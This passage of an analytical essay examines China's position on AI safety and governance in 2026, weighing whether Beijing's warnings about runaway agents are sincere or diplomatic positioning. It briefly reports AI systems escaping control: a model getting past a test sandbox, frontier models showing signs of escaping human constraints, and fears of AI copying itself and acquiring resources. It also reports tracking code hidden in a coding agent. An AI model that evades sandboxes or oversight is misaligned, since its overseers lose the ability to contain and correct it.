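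China's remaining aim is to help decide what counts as a safe model. A blog affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called for a "scientific definition" of model safety instead of one "unilaterally imposed by a single country or company", TNW reported. Wang accused unnamed countries of publishing misleading tests of foreign models to discredit them. The US government's unflattering tests of DeepSeek are an obvious candidate. The framework adds that outsiders can hardly check the safeguards of closed models, which include most of the leading American ones. It states the weaknesses of open models, which most Chinese companies publish, just as plainly.

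China is also trying to write the technical rules for how agents interact. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it proposed a global initiative on how agents should connect and establish trust, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). If other countries adopt Chinese standards for agents' identities, Chinese companies will sell more agents, and American investigators might find agents easier to trace.

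### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to poorer countries by promising to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology".

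The framework names the organisation as a platform for cooperation on safety and calls for common rules and standards. China says it wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI, so the new body gives it a second forum, one that excludes the United States. That absence is a serious weakness in dealing with runaway agents, because most of the known incidents began at American labs, which have no obligations to the organisation. The organisation is more useful to Beijing as a source of votes and customers, and as proof that other countries share China's objections to export controls.

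### Fear of American models

In mid-September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six risks of AI, which HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises in detail. Chen cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking had entered a stage of full automation and "AI against AI" that seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. Chen also said that AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel.

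None of the six risks in HK01's summary of this article is a system that escapes its makers, although the Los Angeles Times connected the article with fears of runaway AI. The danger to party rule comes from "hostile forces" who use deepfakes and fake accounts, and most of the other risks come from foreign governments, criminals or careless users. China's spy chief seems to worry more about who controls agents than about humans losing control of them.

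Chinese suspicion extends to ordinary American software. In July the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic had acknowledged hiding tracking code in it to catch people copying its models, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. The reason is understandable, but a Chinese official could fairly ask what else such a tool might report.

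An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a Chinese assessment that US agencies are already building advanced models into operations against Chinese infrastructure, and says Beijing wants assurances against such attacks. If so, China would be the side asking to discuss the offensive use of agents. The editorial gives no source for this, and no published Chinese text contains such a request. If China did ask, the US would probably ask for the same assurance in return, including about the code that US officials say Volt Typhoon planted.

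### Concern or positioning?

In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

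One reading is that the party's thinkers are worried and are telling officials so. The first version of the safety framework, from September 2024, already said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control, as NDTV notes. That was long before Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, and only four months after the Chinese delegation in Geneva had reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the second version. The third version includes concrete incidents in place of the first version's speculation.

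Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese companies must also pay to meet a mandatory standard, which the government would not need if it only wanted to embarrass American labs.

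The other reading is that Beijing talks about control because doing so makes it look responsible and Washington look at fault. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, collected encouraging statements by Chinese leaders in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but such statements commit those leaders to little. When American executives and researchers gave similar warnings in September, the Chinese response was hostile. China Daily called the executives' appeals to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

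The next day Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. The two statements are consistent if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects the American remedy, a slowdown that would keep American companies ahead. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, instead suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks".

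The regulator's warning and the new framework both appeared in the weeks before Xi's trip to Washington, but they were part of a national cybersecurity week that China holds every September, and the two earlier versions of the framework also came out in that month. The timing is therefore weaker evidence of diplomatic positioning than the contents are. Wang put "technological hegemony" on the same list as runaway agents, and Qiushi had complained earlier in the year of a Western blockade of Chinese AI.

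Each reading is probably right about part of China's position. The concern about agents that escape from companies looks real, because it predates the quarrel with Washington, became more detailed as incidents occurred, and is starting to burden Chinese firms. The positioning is mostly about who should define safety and whether chip controls count as a danger. Brian Tse, who works with experts in both countries, says they "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how to frame and rank them.

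Even if China's leaders sincerely fear agents that escape human control, that would not make them give up agents that obey. The fear could even speed up military use of obedient agents, if the leadership concludes from Mythos that only AI can defend against AI. It does give Beijing a reason to report accidents, but most of the accidents it has been able to discuss so far have been American.
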